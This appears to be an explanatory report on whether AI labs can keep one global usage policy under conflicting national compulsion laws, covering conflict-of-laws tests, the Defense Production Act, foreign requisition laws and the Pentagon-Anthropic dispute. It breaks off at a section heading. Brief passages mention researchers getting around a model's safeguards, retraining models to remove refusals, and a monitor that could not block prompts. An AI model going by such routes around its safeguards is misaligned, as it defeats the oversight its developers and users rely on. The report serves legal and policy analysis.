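# Can an AI lab keep one global usage policy under conflicting national compulsion laws?

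## What would one global policy require, and when do national laws make it impossible?

AI labs, the companies that develop large AI models, publish usage policies that set out what customers may do with those models. These policies typically ban help with weapons, hacking, fraud and child abuse material, and several labs apply the same text in every country they serve. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers everyone who sends input to the company's products, including people who use its Claude models through a cloud provider or another firm's app. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes rules of behavior that apply wherever the company deploys its models.

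A global usage policy can conflict with national compulsion laws. Most regulation prohibits conduct, but a compulsion law lets a state order a company to act, for example by supplying a product or handing over records. In early 2026 the US Department of Defense threatened to use one such law, the Defense Production Act, against Anthropic because the company would not lift two restrictions on military use of Claude. The department then blacklisted the company (Lee, Loring and Ryan, *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

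That dispute was between one lab and its own government, but a lab with customers in dozens of countries has to deal with dozens of governments. Fritz and Giardini, who oversee a Swiss-based tracker called the Digital Policy Alert, counted more than 450 policy and enforcement developments aimed at AI providers in a single year. The count covers developments of every kind, so it indicates how active governments are but not how often their rules conflict.

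### Five things "one policy" can mean

A lab can keep one part of its usage policy the same worldwide while another part varies by country, so it helps to separate the policy into layers.

An AI lab drafts its written usage policy alone and binds customers to it by contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, for example, make compliance with the policy a condition of using the service. But the policy is only partly uniform across countries. It defines a child as anyone under 18 regardless of jurisdiction, but it also prohibits breaking any applicable law "in your jurisdiction", so what that clause prohibits varies by country. Anthropic also reserves the right to sign contracts with certain government customers that tailor the restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, provided it judges the remaining protections adequate.

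The next layer is the model's trained behavior, meaning what it will and will not do when someone asks. The lab controls this imprecisely, through training. OpenAI describes the behavior it intends in a separate document, the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the text is usually up to three months ahead of the models, and that training sometimes teaches behavior inconsistent with it. Lee and colleagues argue that removing trained restraints from a model produces a fundamentally different system with unpredictable behavior. That is a good reason not to remove them hastily, but they also report that Anthropic had already built Claude Gov, a version tuned for national security work with fewer restrictions. A lab can therefore vary this layer if it is willing to train and test another model.

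A safeguard, in the broad sense, is anything that enforces the usage policy, including the refusals trained into the model. The safeguards outside the model are classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers), monitoring for patterns of misuse, and account bans. Whoever operates the service controls these and can change them far more quickly than the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that share one underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with heavy safeguards, and Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners with fewer. When researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier against it in under three weeks.

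Who may access the product at all is a separate matter. Anthropic's contracts bind customers to a list of supported regions as well as to the usage policy. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the exclusion to firms more than half owned by companies from unsupported regions such as China, wherever those firms operate. The lab draws up the list, but a state can shorten it.

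The last issue is who has custody of the model weights and user data. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run the model without the lab's classifiers and retrain it to drop its refusals. Control of the weights depends on who controls the machines that store them, which may belong to the lab, a cloud company or a government. What user data exists depends partly on the lab's own choices. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that it keep customer data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to bypass the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A state can ask for data kept for this purpose.

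### What states demand, and how they reach a lab

State demands on a lab come in six kinds, which strike different layers.

| Demand | What the lab must do | Layer under strain |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Provide a model to the state, perhaps for uses the policy bans | Written policy, access |
| Disclose | Hand over user data, weights or technical records | Custody |
| Alter | Change the model or its safeguards, by removing a refusal or adding a filter | Trained behavior, safeguards |
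| Localize | Store or process certain data inside the country | Custody |
| Withhold | Stop serving certain people, firms or countries | Access |
| Keep silent | Tell nobody about an order | Any layer the order touches |

Lee and colleagues insist on the difference between supplying a product and altering it. An order to sell an existing product leaves its design unchanged, while an order to sell it without its controls gives the state a role in designing it. Secrecy requirements have a separate row because they can stop a company from keeping promises it could otherwise keep. OpenAI has promised that ChatGPT will mark, in each response, any content it omits for legal reasons. The company could keep that promise under an ordinary content law, but not if the order to remove the content were itself secret.

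A demand matters only if the state has some hold on the lab. The strongest hold is incorporation, because the home state can reach the company's directors, bank accounts and headquarters, and moving the company abroad to escape is slow and may itself need permission. A state can also fine or arrest staff on its territory, and an order can concern employees directly. In June 2026, for example, the US government told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from two models. A state can search or seize servers on its territory and close its market to the lab. The European Union may not need a sale to have a hold, since Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's AI Act can cover models that a company never releases to the public.

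Anthropic sells partly through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a government with no direct power over Anthropic may still have power over a supplier it depends on. A government may also have power over a company through its owners. Anthropic's 2025 rule on Chinese-owned firms is based on the reasoning that a parent company's home state can compel the parent to share data or work with intelligence services, and that basing a subsidiary abroad offers little protection.

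A single conversation can involve a company from one country, a server in another and a user in a third, and all three states may claim authority over it. Most of the hard cases arise when a state claims that its law governs conduct, data or people outside its borders, which lawyers call extraterritorial reach.

### A test for uniformity

The following sorting test combines the courts' definition of a conflict of laws with the red lines that labs set for themselves, such as OpenAI's commitment not to let its models enable mass surveillance. No court or lab applies the test in this form.

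Whether one global policy is possible depends first on whether the national laws forbid actions or require them. A statute that forbids a company to refuse an order counts as a requirement, despite its wording. If every law only forbids, the lab can combine the prohibitions and obey all of them everywhere. *SCITUS* (2026), a compliance framework for Canada, found the requirements there mostly additive and concluded that satisfying all of them costs less than paying for the legal analysis to establish the minimum. Canada is a relatively easy case because its federal and provincial rules share one constitution, but the paper still identifies four types of genuine conflict.

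Obeying the strictest rule everywhere can make a lab's models much less useful. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was purely a prohibition, barring access for foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it complied in the only uniform way it could, by switching both models off for everybody. The public got Fable 5 back on July 1, nearly three weeks later.

Things change once some law requires an act. Call R the set of all acts that some country's law requires of the lab, F the set of all acts that some country's law forbids it, and L the acts that its own red lines rule out. One worldwide rule is possible only if nothing in R also appears in F or L:

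R ∩ (F ∪ L) = ∅

"Acts" here means kinds of act, such as keeping a conversation for a year. If a required kind of act is also in F, a uniform policy is impossible. The lab's options then depend on whether the two laws ever bind the same instance of that act. If one law governs users in one country and the other governs users elsewhere, the lab can fork, which means running different rules, safeguards or models for different places or customers. If both laws bind the lab for the same instance, there is a true conflict, which forking cannot resolve.

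When a lab's policy conflicts with L alone, the lab still has a choice. Anthropic's policy forbids customers to use Claude to identify content for a government to censor. If a country ordered Anthropic to provide that service, and no other law prohibited it, Anthropic could lawfully comply. It would have to choose between giving up its rule in that country, fighting the order and leaving. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) similarly makes an exception for legal compliance in its rule that localization in ChatGPT must never override any principle above the lowest level of authority.

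To fork its policy, a lab must also be able to tell which law applies to whom. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that nobody has settled whether legislators, courts, developers or users decide the relevant jurisdiction for an AI system. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to evaluate whether they need controls on users' nationality. A lab without such controls cannot apply a forked policy and has to shut down access instead.

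"True conflict" is a term from American case law, and courts read it narrowly. The Supreme Court held in *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993) that no conflict exists where a company can comply with the laws of both countries. In *In re Vitamin C Antitrust Litigation* (FindLaw), a federal appeals court applied that standard to Chinese manufacturers who had fixed the export price of vitamin C. The court found a true conflict because Chinese law required the price-fixing and American antitrust law prohibited it. It considered what Chinese law required on its face, without weighing how severely China would have punished disobedience.

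Under this definition, many conflicts are smaller than claimed. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) rates European and American trade-secret protection as directly incompatible with China's duty to file information about algorithms with a regulator. But trade-secret law mainly protects an owner against other people, and does not generally stop the owner from disclosing its own secret. A lab that files in China may lose something valuable, which is a reason to stay out of China, but filing does not break European or American law. An export control that prohibited sending the same technical details to China would directly conflict with the filing duty.

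A true conflict between national laws does not by itself excuse the company caught in it. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Foreign State Compulsion* explains that international law has no general rule requiring a state to waive its own law because another state's law contradicts it. American courts may excuse a violation, or soften the penalty, if the company faces severe punishment abroad and has tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. The manufacturers in the vitamin C case won a dismissal, but an appeals court in Washington upheld sanctions against Chinese banks that had defied an American subpoena. It did so even assuming that China would have punished the banks for complying and that they had acted in good faith, according to the American Law Institute's *D.C. Circuit Court Cites Foreign Relations 4th* (2019).

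### The test on an invented lab

Take a lab named Larch, incorporated in country A, with customers in A, B and C. Four rules apply to it.

| Country | Rule | How the state reaches Larch |
|---|---|---|
| A | No AI service may imitate a real person's voice for users in A | Customers |
| B | Providers must keep conversations with users in B for a year | Customers |
| C | Providers may not keep a conversation with a user in C beyond 30 days | Customers |
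| A | Companies incorporated in A must keep every conversation about explosives for a year, wherever the user is | Incorporation |

Larch can keep one policy by blocking voice imitation worldwide, because the voice ban only forbids a use and doesn't require one. The only drawback is that a comedian in B loses a tool that B's law allows.

B's retention duty would also permit uniformity if it stood alone, since Larch could keep everyone's conversations for a year. C's limit rules that out. No single retention period satisfies both countries. Yet an ordinary conversation has its user in one country or the other, so Larch can run two settings: a year for B, 30 days for C. This is a fork, and a shallow one. It touches only the custody of data, while the written bans, the model and the classifiers stay the same in all three countries. (It is not quite watertight. A resident of B who logs in from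 a hotel in C may fall under both laws.)

Now a quarry manager in C asks Larch's model about blasting. On day 31, A's law requires Larch to keep that conversation and C's law forbids it. This is a true conflict, because Larch cannot obey both laws. Separate settings for A and C do not help, since both laws apply to the same record. Larch could stop serving C, which would prevent new cases but would not resolve the conflict over conversations it already holds. The conflict would end if C's statute made an exception for records that a foreign law obliges a company to keep, and much real diplomacy over data consists of writing such exceptions.

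The conflict is also small. It affects only the records of users in C on one subject, and only after 30 days. A lab in this position can keep its global policy, except for one rule as it applies to those records.

A lab's own red lines can conflict with a national law just as a foreign statute can. Suppose the table did not include C's law, but Larch had publicly promised all its users deletion after 30 days. B's duty would then conflict only with that promise, not with another law. Larch could comply in B, but the promise would then no longer hold worldwide.

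### Where the test gives out

The test depends on knowing what each law requires, which often nobody can say. In the vitamin C litigation, which buyers brought in 2005, China's Ministry of Commerce made that government's first official appearance in an American court to say that Chinese law had compelled the price-fixing. The trial judge disagreed, and after a jury verdict in 2013 the court awarded about $148 million. An appeals court reversed in 2016 out of deference to the ministry. The Supreme Court found that deference excessive in 2018 and sent the case back, and the appeals court reversed again after examining the Chinese rules for itself. One difficulty was that China had told the World Trade Organization that it gave up export administration of vitamin C from 2002. Those rules were at least written down and covered a single commodity. A lab facing a broadly worded duty to assist national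 security has less to go on, and may learn what the duty means only when an official invokes it.

The test also fails when orders are secret, so any public count of true conflicts is a minimum. If A's rule on explosives were a confidential instruction to Larch's legal department, then C's regulator, the users and most of Larch's own employees would see only the other three rules and conclude that a fork had resolved every conflict.

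The test also does not detect cases where a government gets its way without legally compelling the lab. A state can cancel contracts, delay a license or make it known that a rival is more cooperative. Any of these can change a lab's policy more than a statute would. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, the company was still free to keep both of its restrictions, but it lost the business by doing so.

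## Can a government order a lab to supply its model without the usual restrictions?

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the government make companies supply the military. Congress passed it during the Korean War, with factories and raw materials in mind. The Defense Department threatened to use the act against Anthropic but never did, so no court has decided whether the act can override a lab's restrictions. The answer probably depends on how much the government demands. It has clear authority to buy a lab's ordinary product ahead of other customers, an arguable case for buying it without the usage policy, and a weak case for making the lab retrain its model.

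### What the act lets a president order

Title I of the Defense Production Act contains the powers of compulsion. One of them, which the government uses all the time, lets the president require a company to perform a defense contract before any other. An order that carries this priority is called a rated order. Commerce Department regulations provide two ratings, DO and DX. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. A company must also put the rating on whatever it buys to fill the order, so a lab would pass the rating on to the cloud firm that rents it computing power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government already buys software and IT services this way.

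Title I also lets the president "require acceptance and performance" of contracts by anyone he finds capable of performing them. Without this power, a company could avoid the priority requirement by declining the contract.

Allocation is the broadest power. It lets the president distribute materials, services and facilities "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. In the Korean War the government used it to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian production. The government has barely used the power since, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, although Rozenshtein points to some redirection of medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Baker describes the wording as the sort government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Because a usage policy is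 a set of conditions on a service, a president could claim that "upon such conditions" lets him replace the lab's conditions with his own.

The act requires a finding of scarcity only when the president uses Title I "to control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The president must then find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes these findings as a condition on Title I as a whole, which is broader than the statute's text. Rationing a model among hospitals and banks might require the findings, but ordering one lab to serve the Pentagon would not. Scarcity is therefore a poor defense for a lab that receives a single rated order.

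A Commerce regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13, provides better defenses by listing grounds for rejecting rated orders. A supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment", or if it does not supply the item or perform the service ordered. It may also refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. That ground could protect the versions without refusal training that some labs keep for internal testing. A supplier can rely on these grounds only if it treats its customers alike, and the Commerce Department can direct it to accept the order anyway. The supplier has 10 or 15 working days to reply, depending on the rating. If it cannot deliver on the requested date, it must say so and offer the earliest date it can deliver.

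Willfully disobeying an order under Title I is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large lab, but the prospect of prison would concern its executives. The act also protects a company from paying damages if obeying an order causes it to break another contract. That protection holds in American courts, but a German customer with a contract under German law could still sue in Germany.

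The Biden administration used a much milder part of the act on AI companies. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, drew on the information-gathering power in Title VII. It required companies to report on the training of their most powerful models, the results of red-team tests (attempts to make a model misbehave) and the model weights. It did not regulate whom companies served or on what terms. Republicans still called it overreach, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025. Rozenshtein observes that Biden's order makes it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all, but the order offers little evidence of what Title I allows.

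### Faster access to the ordinary product

Nobody seriously disputes that the government can demand the product a lab sells to other customers and get it first. Suppose Larch, the invented lab from the previous section, can answer 100 million requests a day and has sold all of that capacity. If the government places a rated order for 20 million requests a day, Larch must accept it and delay 20 million requests from other customers, including customers abroad if they share the same machines.

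Larch can keep its usage policy in this case, because the government is buying on Larch's regular terms and the regulation lets Larch turn away a buyer who rejects those terms. Larch could still object that it cannot deliver by the date requested, or that it has already committed its machines to earlier rated orders. Those objections would affect the timing but not the government's right to buy.

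An American rating also does not legally bind companies outside the United States. The Pentagon has arrangements with several allied defense ministries, which encourage their own companies to put American orders first, but participation by the companies is voluntary. If Larch rented its computers from a foreign cloud firm that had no American operations, the order could not require that firm to serve Larch ahead of other customers.

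### The same model without the contractual limits

The dispute with Anthropic was most likely about supplying Claude without the clauses that barred its use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Defense Department had originally accepted these limits, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all of its AI contracts include an any-lawful-use clause, which lets the government use a model for any purpose the law permits.

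Rozenshtein sets out how each side would describe such a demand. The government would say that it wants an existing product, because the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the contract changes. It could send a rated order and have the Commerce Department override Anthropic's usual right to insist on its regular terms, or it could use allocation and impose its own conditions. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service it sells, so Claude without them is a new product that it offers to no one.

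The label matters because the act may not cover new products. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have both taken the view that the government can make a company accept a contract for something it does not ordinarily make. Baker thinks the text does not give the government that power, and that Congress would have needed to state it clearly. The Commerce regulation partly supports him, since it lets suppliers refuse orders for items they do not supply. A court would have to decide for itself what the act means, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on ambiguous statutes.

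Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher who has studied how the DPA applies to AI, considers neither side's argument "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language favors the government.

That may give allocation too much weight. The Commerce Department's regulations reserve it for cases where rated orders cannot secure enough supply, or where relying on them would severely disrupt the economy for a long time. A lab can run short of computing capacity, but the Pentagon's complaint was about permission for uses such as surveillance, which is not in limited supply. However, this restriction is a Commerce Department policy that the department can change, whereas the words "upon such conditions" are in the statute.

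A lab can also weaken its position by varying its terms between customers. As the previous section described, Anthropic tailors its restrictions for certain government customers, and the government could argue that a term the company negotiates is not "regularly established". Anthropic could answer that it has never negotiated away these two limits. A lab that applied identical terms to every customer would have a stronger defense under § 700.13.

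Even if the government won and a restriction were removed from the contract, the model might still refuse the request, or a classifier might block it. Rozenshtein's analysis goes from changing contract terms to retraining the model, skipping the intermediate demand that the lab switch off its classifiers. The lab's case against that demand would depend heavily on what it already supplies. Anthropic already supplies the model behind Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5, so it would struggle to argue that a lightly safeguarded version is a product it does not supply. A lab that had only ever sold one fully safeguarded version could make that argument more convincingly.

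### A retrained model

If the model's refusals are trained into its weights, the government may want the lab to remove them by retraining. A retrained model looks much more like a new product than does an existing model supplied under a new contract. Retraining may also change the model's behavior in unintended ways.

The government could argue from the act's text that retraining is a service it can order, because the act defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. AI labs train models, and many fine-tune them for particular customers. But a lab could answer that customizing a model and removing its safeguards are different services, and that offering one does not mean it offers the other.

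The major questions doctrine is another obstacle for the government, because it leads courts to expect clear words from Congress before they accept that an agency has a power of vast economic or political importance. Rozenshtein notes that the Supreme Court had recently relied on it against the core of the Trump administration's emergency tariffs. The government's best answer is that the DPA is openly a law for directing the economy, so Congress plainly did authorize some compulsion. That answer works well for priority orders but less well for orders to redesign a product, which the act never explicitly mentions.

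The nearest precedents concern locked iPhones. In 2015 and 2016 the US government asked courts to order Apple to help unlock phones seized in criminal investigations. It relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 statute that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers.

One of the phones had belonged to a gunman in the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California. A magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would disable the phone's protections against repeated passcode guesses. Apple refused and asked the court to cancel the order, arguing among other things that the government was compelling it to speak by making it write code. The FBI then found another way into the phone and withdrew its request in March 2016, before the court ruled on Apple's objections.

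In the other leading case, which came from a drug investigation in Brooklyn, the magistrate judge refused the government's request because he found no legal authority for the order. In his view, Congress had declined to grant this power, and the government wanted a judge to supply it instead. The technical work was modest, since the phone ran an older operating system and Apple already had the means to extract data from it and had done so for the government many times before. The refusal therefore did not depend on Apple having to build something new, although people often read the decision as protection against that.

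The iPhone cases give a lab only limited help. The San Bernardino request resembles forced retraining fairly closely, since both would make a company engineer a weaker version of its own product, but the case ended without a final ruling. The Brooklyn ruling concerned a statute that only fills gaps in other laws, whereas the DPA expressly lets the government compel companies. Rozenshtein accepts that this would give the government a stronger legal case than the FBI had, but he still thinks courts might balk at an order to build something fundamentally at odds with a company's product.

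A lab could also invoke the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. If choosing how a model responds is an editorial decision, an order to remove its refusals on surveillance would force the lab to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic curation of content is protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that protection extends. The government could reply that it is buying a tool for its own agencies, where nobody will mistake the output for the lab's opinion. Scholars disagree about whether training a model is expression. The First Amendment argument looks stronger against an order to retrain the model than against an order to change the contract terms, which would not alter the model's responses.

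The government would have had a better chance of taking the weights and doing the retraining itself under the original act, which included a power to requisition property. Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. An order to sell a copy of the weights would have to rely on Title I, and a lab that offers its models only as a hosted service could argue that the weights are an item it does not supply. A lab that publishes its weights could not make that argument, but the government could download them without an order.

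If an order did arrive, Bullock expects a lab would comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. The threat of prosecution discourages open defiance. Complying first is tolerable in a dispute over contract terms, because the old terms can be restored if the lab wins. It is worse when the government demands weights, because a court cannot erase what engineers have learned by copying and studying the model.

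### Where the law stands in December 2026

Most of the DPA is temporary, and Congress keeps renewing it at the last moment. Congress let those parts lapse in October and November 2025, then revived them until January 30, 2026, and extended them to September 30 in the annual defense bill, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

Section 2004 of a stopgap budget law, the Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027, contains the current extension of the DPA, which moves its expiry date from September 30 to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the Senate passed the law 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and it took effect when the president signed it on September 2. The compulsion powers were therefore still in force on December 5, with six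 days to run. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that Congress had not yet passed another stopgap when it returned from its Thanksgiving recess, though senators were discussing one that would last until February or March. A new budget law would renew the DPA only if it included a clause to that effect, as September's did.

A lapse would not free a lab from an order it had already received. The law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies cannot issue new rated contracts during a lapse or add ratings to unrated ones. But existing rated contracts continue, and agencies can arguably place new orders under some of them. A lab with an open-ended rated contract might therefore keep receiving orders after the statute expires.

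In October 2026 President Trump invoked the act and announced $150 million to raise gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Days earlier the Energy Department had committed $42 million from a $1 billion fund to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). These payments show how loosely administrations interpret "national defense", and *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) criticizes presidents of both parties for this. But the payments come under the act's financing powers, so they are not precedents for forcing a company to sell something.

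A House bill, H.R. 7688, would renew the act until 2031 and amend Title I. Members introduced it on February 25, 2026, one day after Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive and made his threat. The Financial Services Committee approved an amended version 41 to 0 in April. As of mid-August, the bill had no counterpart in the Senate.

The Congressional Research Service expects the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) to narrow Title I by letting a president use its powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. But the bill puts that condition in the same subsection as the scarcity findings, which covers control of the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. Read literally, the condition would apply only to that kind of control, so a president could still send a rated order to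 a single lab without an emergency. Even if the condition applied to all of Title I, a president could meet it by declaring a national emergency.

The bill's other changes would do little for a lab. It would strike "or appropriate" from "necessary or appropriate", so a president would have to consider an order necessary. It would cap control of civilian distribution at one year, with a possible 180-day extension, and raise the maximum fine to $100,000. It would leave in place "upon such conditions" and the power to force acceptance, and it does not settle whether the government can demand a new product. One clause would let agencies waive regulations to buy critical technologies faster. If that term covered AI models, an agency might try to waive the grounds for rejection in § 700.13, which are a lab's clearest protection today.

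### Emergency production laws elsewhere

Other governments have comparable powers, and several are stronger on paper than Title I. Most of these powers can be used only in some kind of emergency, whereas American officials routinely issue rated orders in peacetime.

The European Union has the weakest version of this power. The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission send companies "priority-rated requests" once the member states have activated an emergency mode. A company may decline, and the regulation does not let the Commission rewrite its terms if it does. If the company accepts, it must put the request ahead of its other contracts, and the regulation shields it from liability for any contracts it breaks as a result. The mechanism covers crisis-relevant goods, so it is a poor fit for a model offered as an online service.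 The EU's Chips Act of 2023 goes further by allowing mandatory priority orders for certain semiconductor plants in a crisis, but it covers hardware.

In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make regulations with nearly the force of an Act of Parliament in an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. The act expressly allows them to requisition property, with or without compensation. It does not mention software, but the general power is wide enough to cover services and override a supplier's terms. The regulations must be urgently needed and proportionate, and Parliament must approve them within a week. They lapse after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. Ministers did not use the power even during the coronavirus pandemic.

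Canada's Emergencies Act explicitly covers services. In several types of emergency, the federal government can direct people to provide essential services of a type they are competent to provide, for reasonable compensation. It used this power in February 2022 to get tow trucks to clear protesters' vehicles from Ottawa, though a federal court later found that declaring the emergency had been unreasonable. The word "competent" would matter to a lab. The American regulation lets a company object that it does not perform a service, but the Canadian wording covers services it could perform, and any lab that trained a model is competent to retrain it. Such an order could also displace the supplier's terms, since the company would be working under a state direction rather than its own contract.

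France has perhaps the broadest requisition law of any democracy. Since a 2023 reform, its Defense Code has allowed the government to requisition any person or company, and all goods and services, needed to counter a present or foreseeable threat to the nation's essential activities. A foreseeable threat is a much lower bar than a declared war. The cabinet can order a requisition by decree. The order, with compensation, replaces the contract, so the lab would have no contract in which to include its usage policy. The measures must be proportionate to the threat, and a lab could challenge the decree in the administrative courts.

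Under China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, once the national legislature's standing committee orders a general or partial mobilization, every organization must accept the lawful requisition of "civilian resources". The law defines these as facilities, equipment, premises and other materials used in production, services and daily life. The definition does not mention software, though it covers the servers that run it, and separate provisions let the state take control of telecommunications and information networks. If the military needs a requisitioned resource altered, the organization given that task must alter it to the military's specifications, at the state's expense. American lawyers are still arguing about whether their government can compel such changes. If a model counts as a resource under the Chinese law, it is hard to see how a supplier's terms could survive this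 requirement, or why a court would treat retraining as different in kind from other alterations.

How much these laws affect a lab depends on what it has in the country. France could enforce a decree against Mistral because the company's headquarters, engineers and weights are within the state's reach. If an American lab had a sales office in Paris, the decree could reach that office and whatever was running on French servers. It would not reach the lab's engineers in California, so nobody in France could carry out an order to retrain the model.

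## What happened when a lab refused a government's terms?

Anthropic kept both of its limits on military use. The government moved to stop using Claude, Anthropic's model, and told military contractors to stop dealing with the company, but the Pentagon never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act. One federal court has since ruled that the government was illegally punishing Anthropic for public criticism, while another has upheld the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its own systems.

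### The two limits

US intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, set out the undisputed history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). From March 2025 the military used Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, under a looser usage policy than the public one. The Claude Gov policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and strike it by itself. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it was never a global rule.

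Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either limit, and might never have found out if the Pentagon had broken one. After it delivered the model to the Pentagon or a main contractor, it could not see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything.

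The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed the company to a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth's memorandum of January 9, 2026 extended this demand to all of the department's AI contracts.

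Under an any-lawful-use clause, the customer may go ahead with a use that no law addresses. If Congress or the department itself later loosens a rule, the clause permits more uses without new negotiation with the lab.

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about them by email with Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, from December until early March.

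### From ultimatum to ban

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets officials exclude a supplier from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, because one implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

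Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that he was ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

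Hegseth's order could have hurt Anthropic far more than the loss of federal customers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude on their clouds and hold military contracts. Read literally, the order made them choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

Civilian agencies that had not been part of the argument over weapons acted within hours or days. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the Treasury removed it, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The director of the housing finance regulator announced that the agency was ending all use of Anthropic products.

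The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on March 2, Hegseth signed the designations on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days.

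### The two supply-chain laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes with similar wording. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after a 2010 Senate report warned of counterfeit parts and malicious code in military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

| | § 3252 | § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
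| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| What officials must find | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and no less intrusive measure is reasonably available | The same |
| Further steps | Consult procurement officials, and tell Congress which milder measures they considered | Notify the supplier and let it respond, beforehand unless the matter is urgent |
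| What officials can cut off | The supplier's work on national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor | The agency's contracts with the supplier, and subcontracts that use it for the agency's work |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal trial court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

Neither law lets a defense secretary ban a product from other agencies or forbid contractors to use it in their private business. Government lawyers eventually conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors, but they would not agree to an injunction against it.

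Anthropic had to sue twice because the second law allows challenges in only one court. On March 9 it filed one case in San Francisco against the § 3252 designation and the two posted orders, and another in Washington against the § 4713 designation.

### The San Francisco ruling

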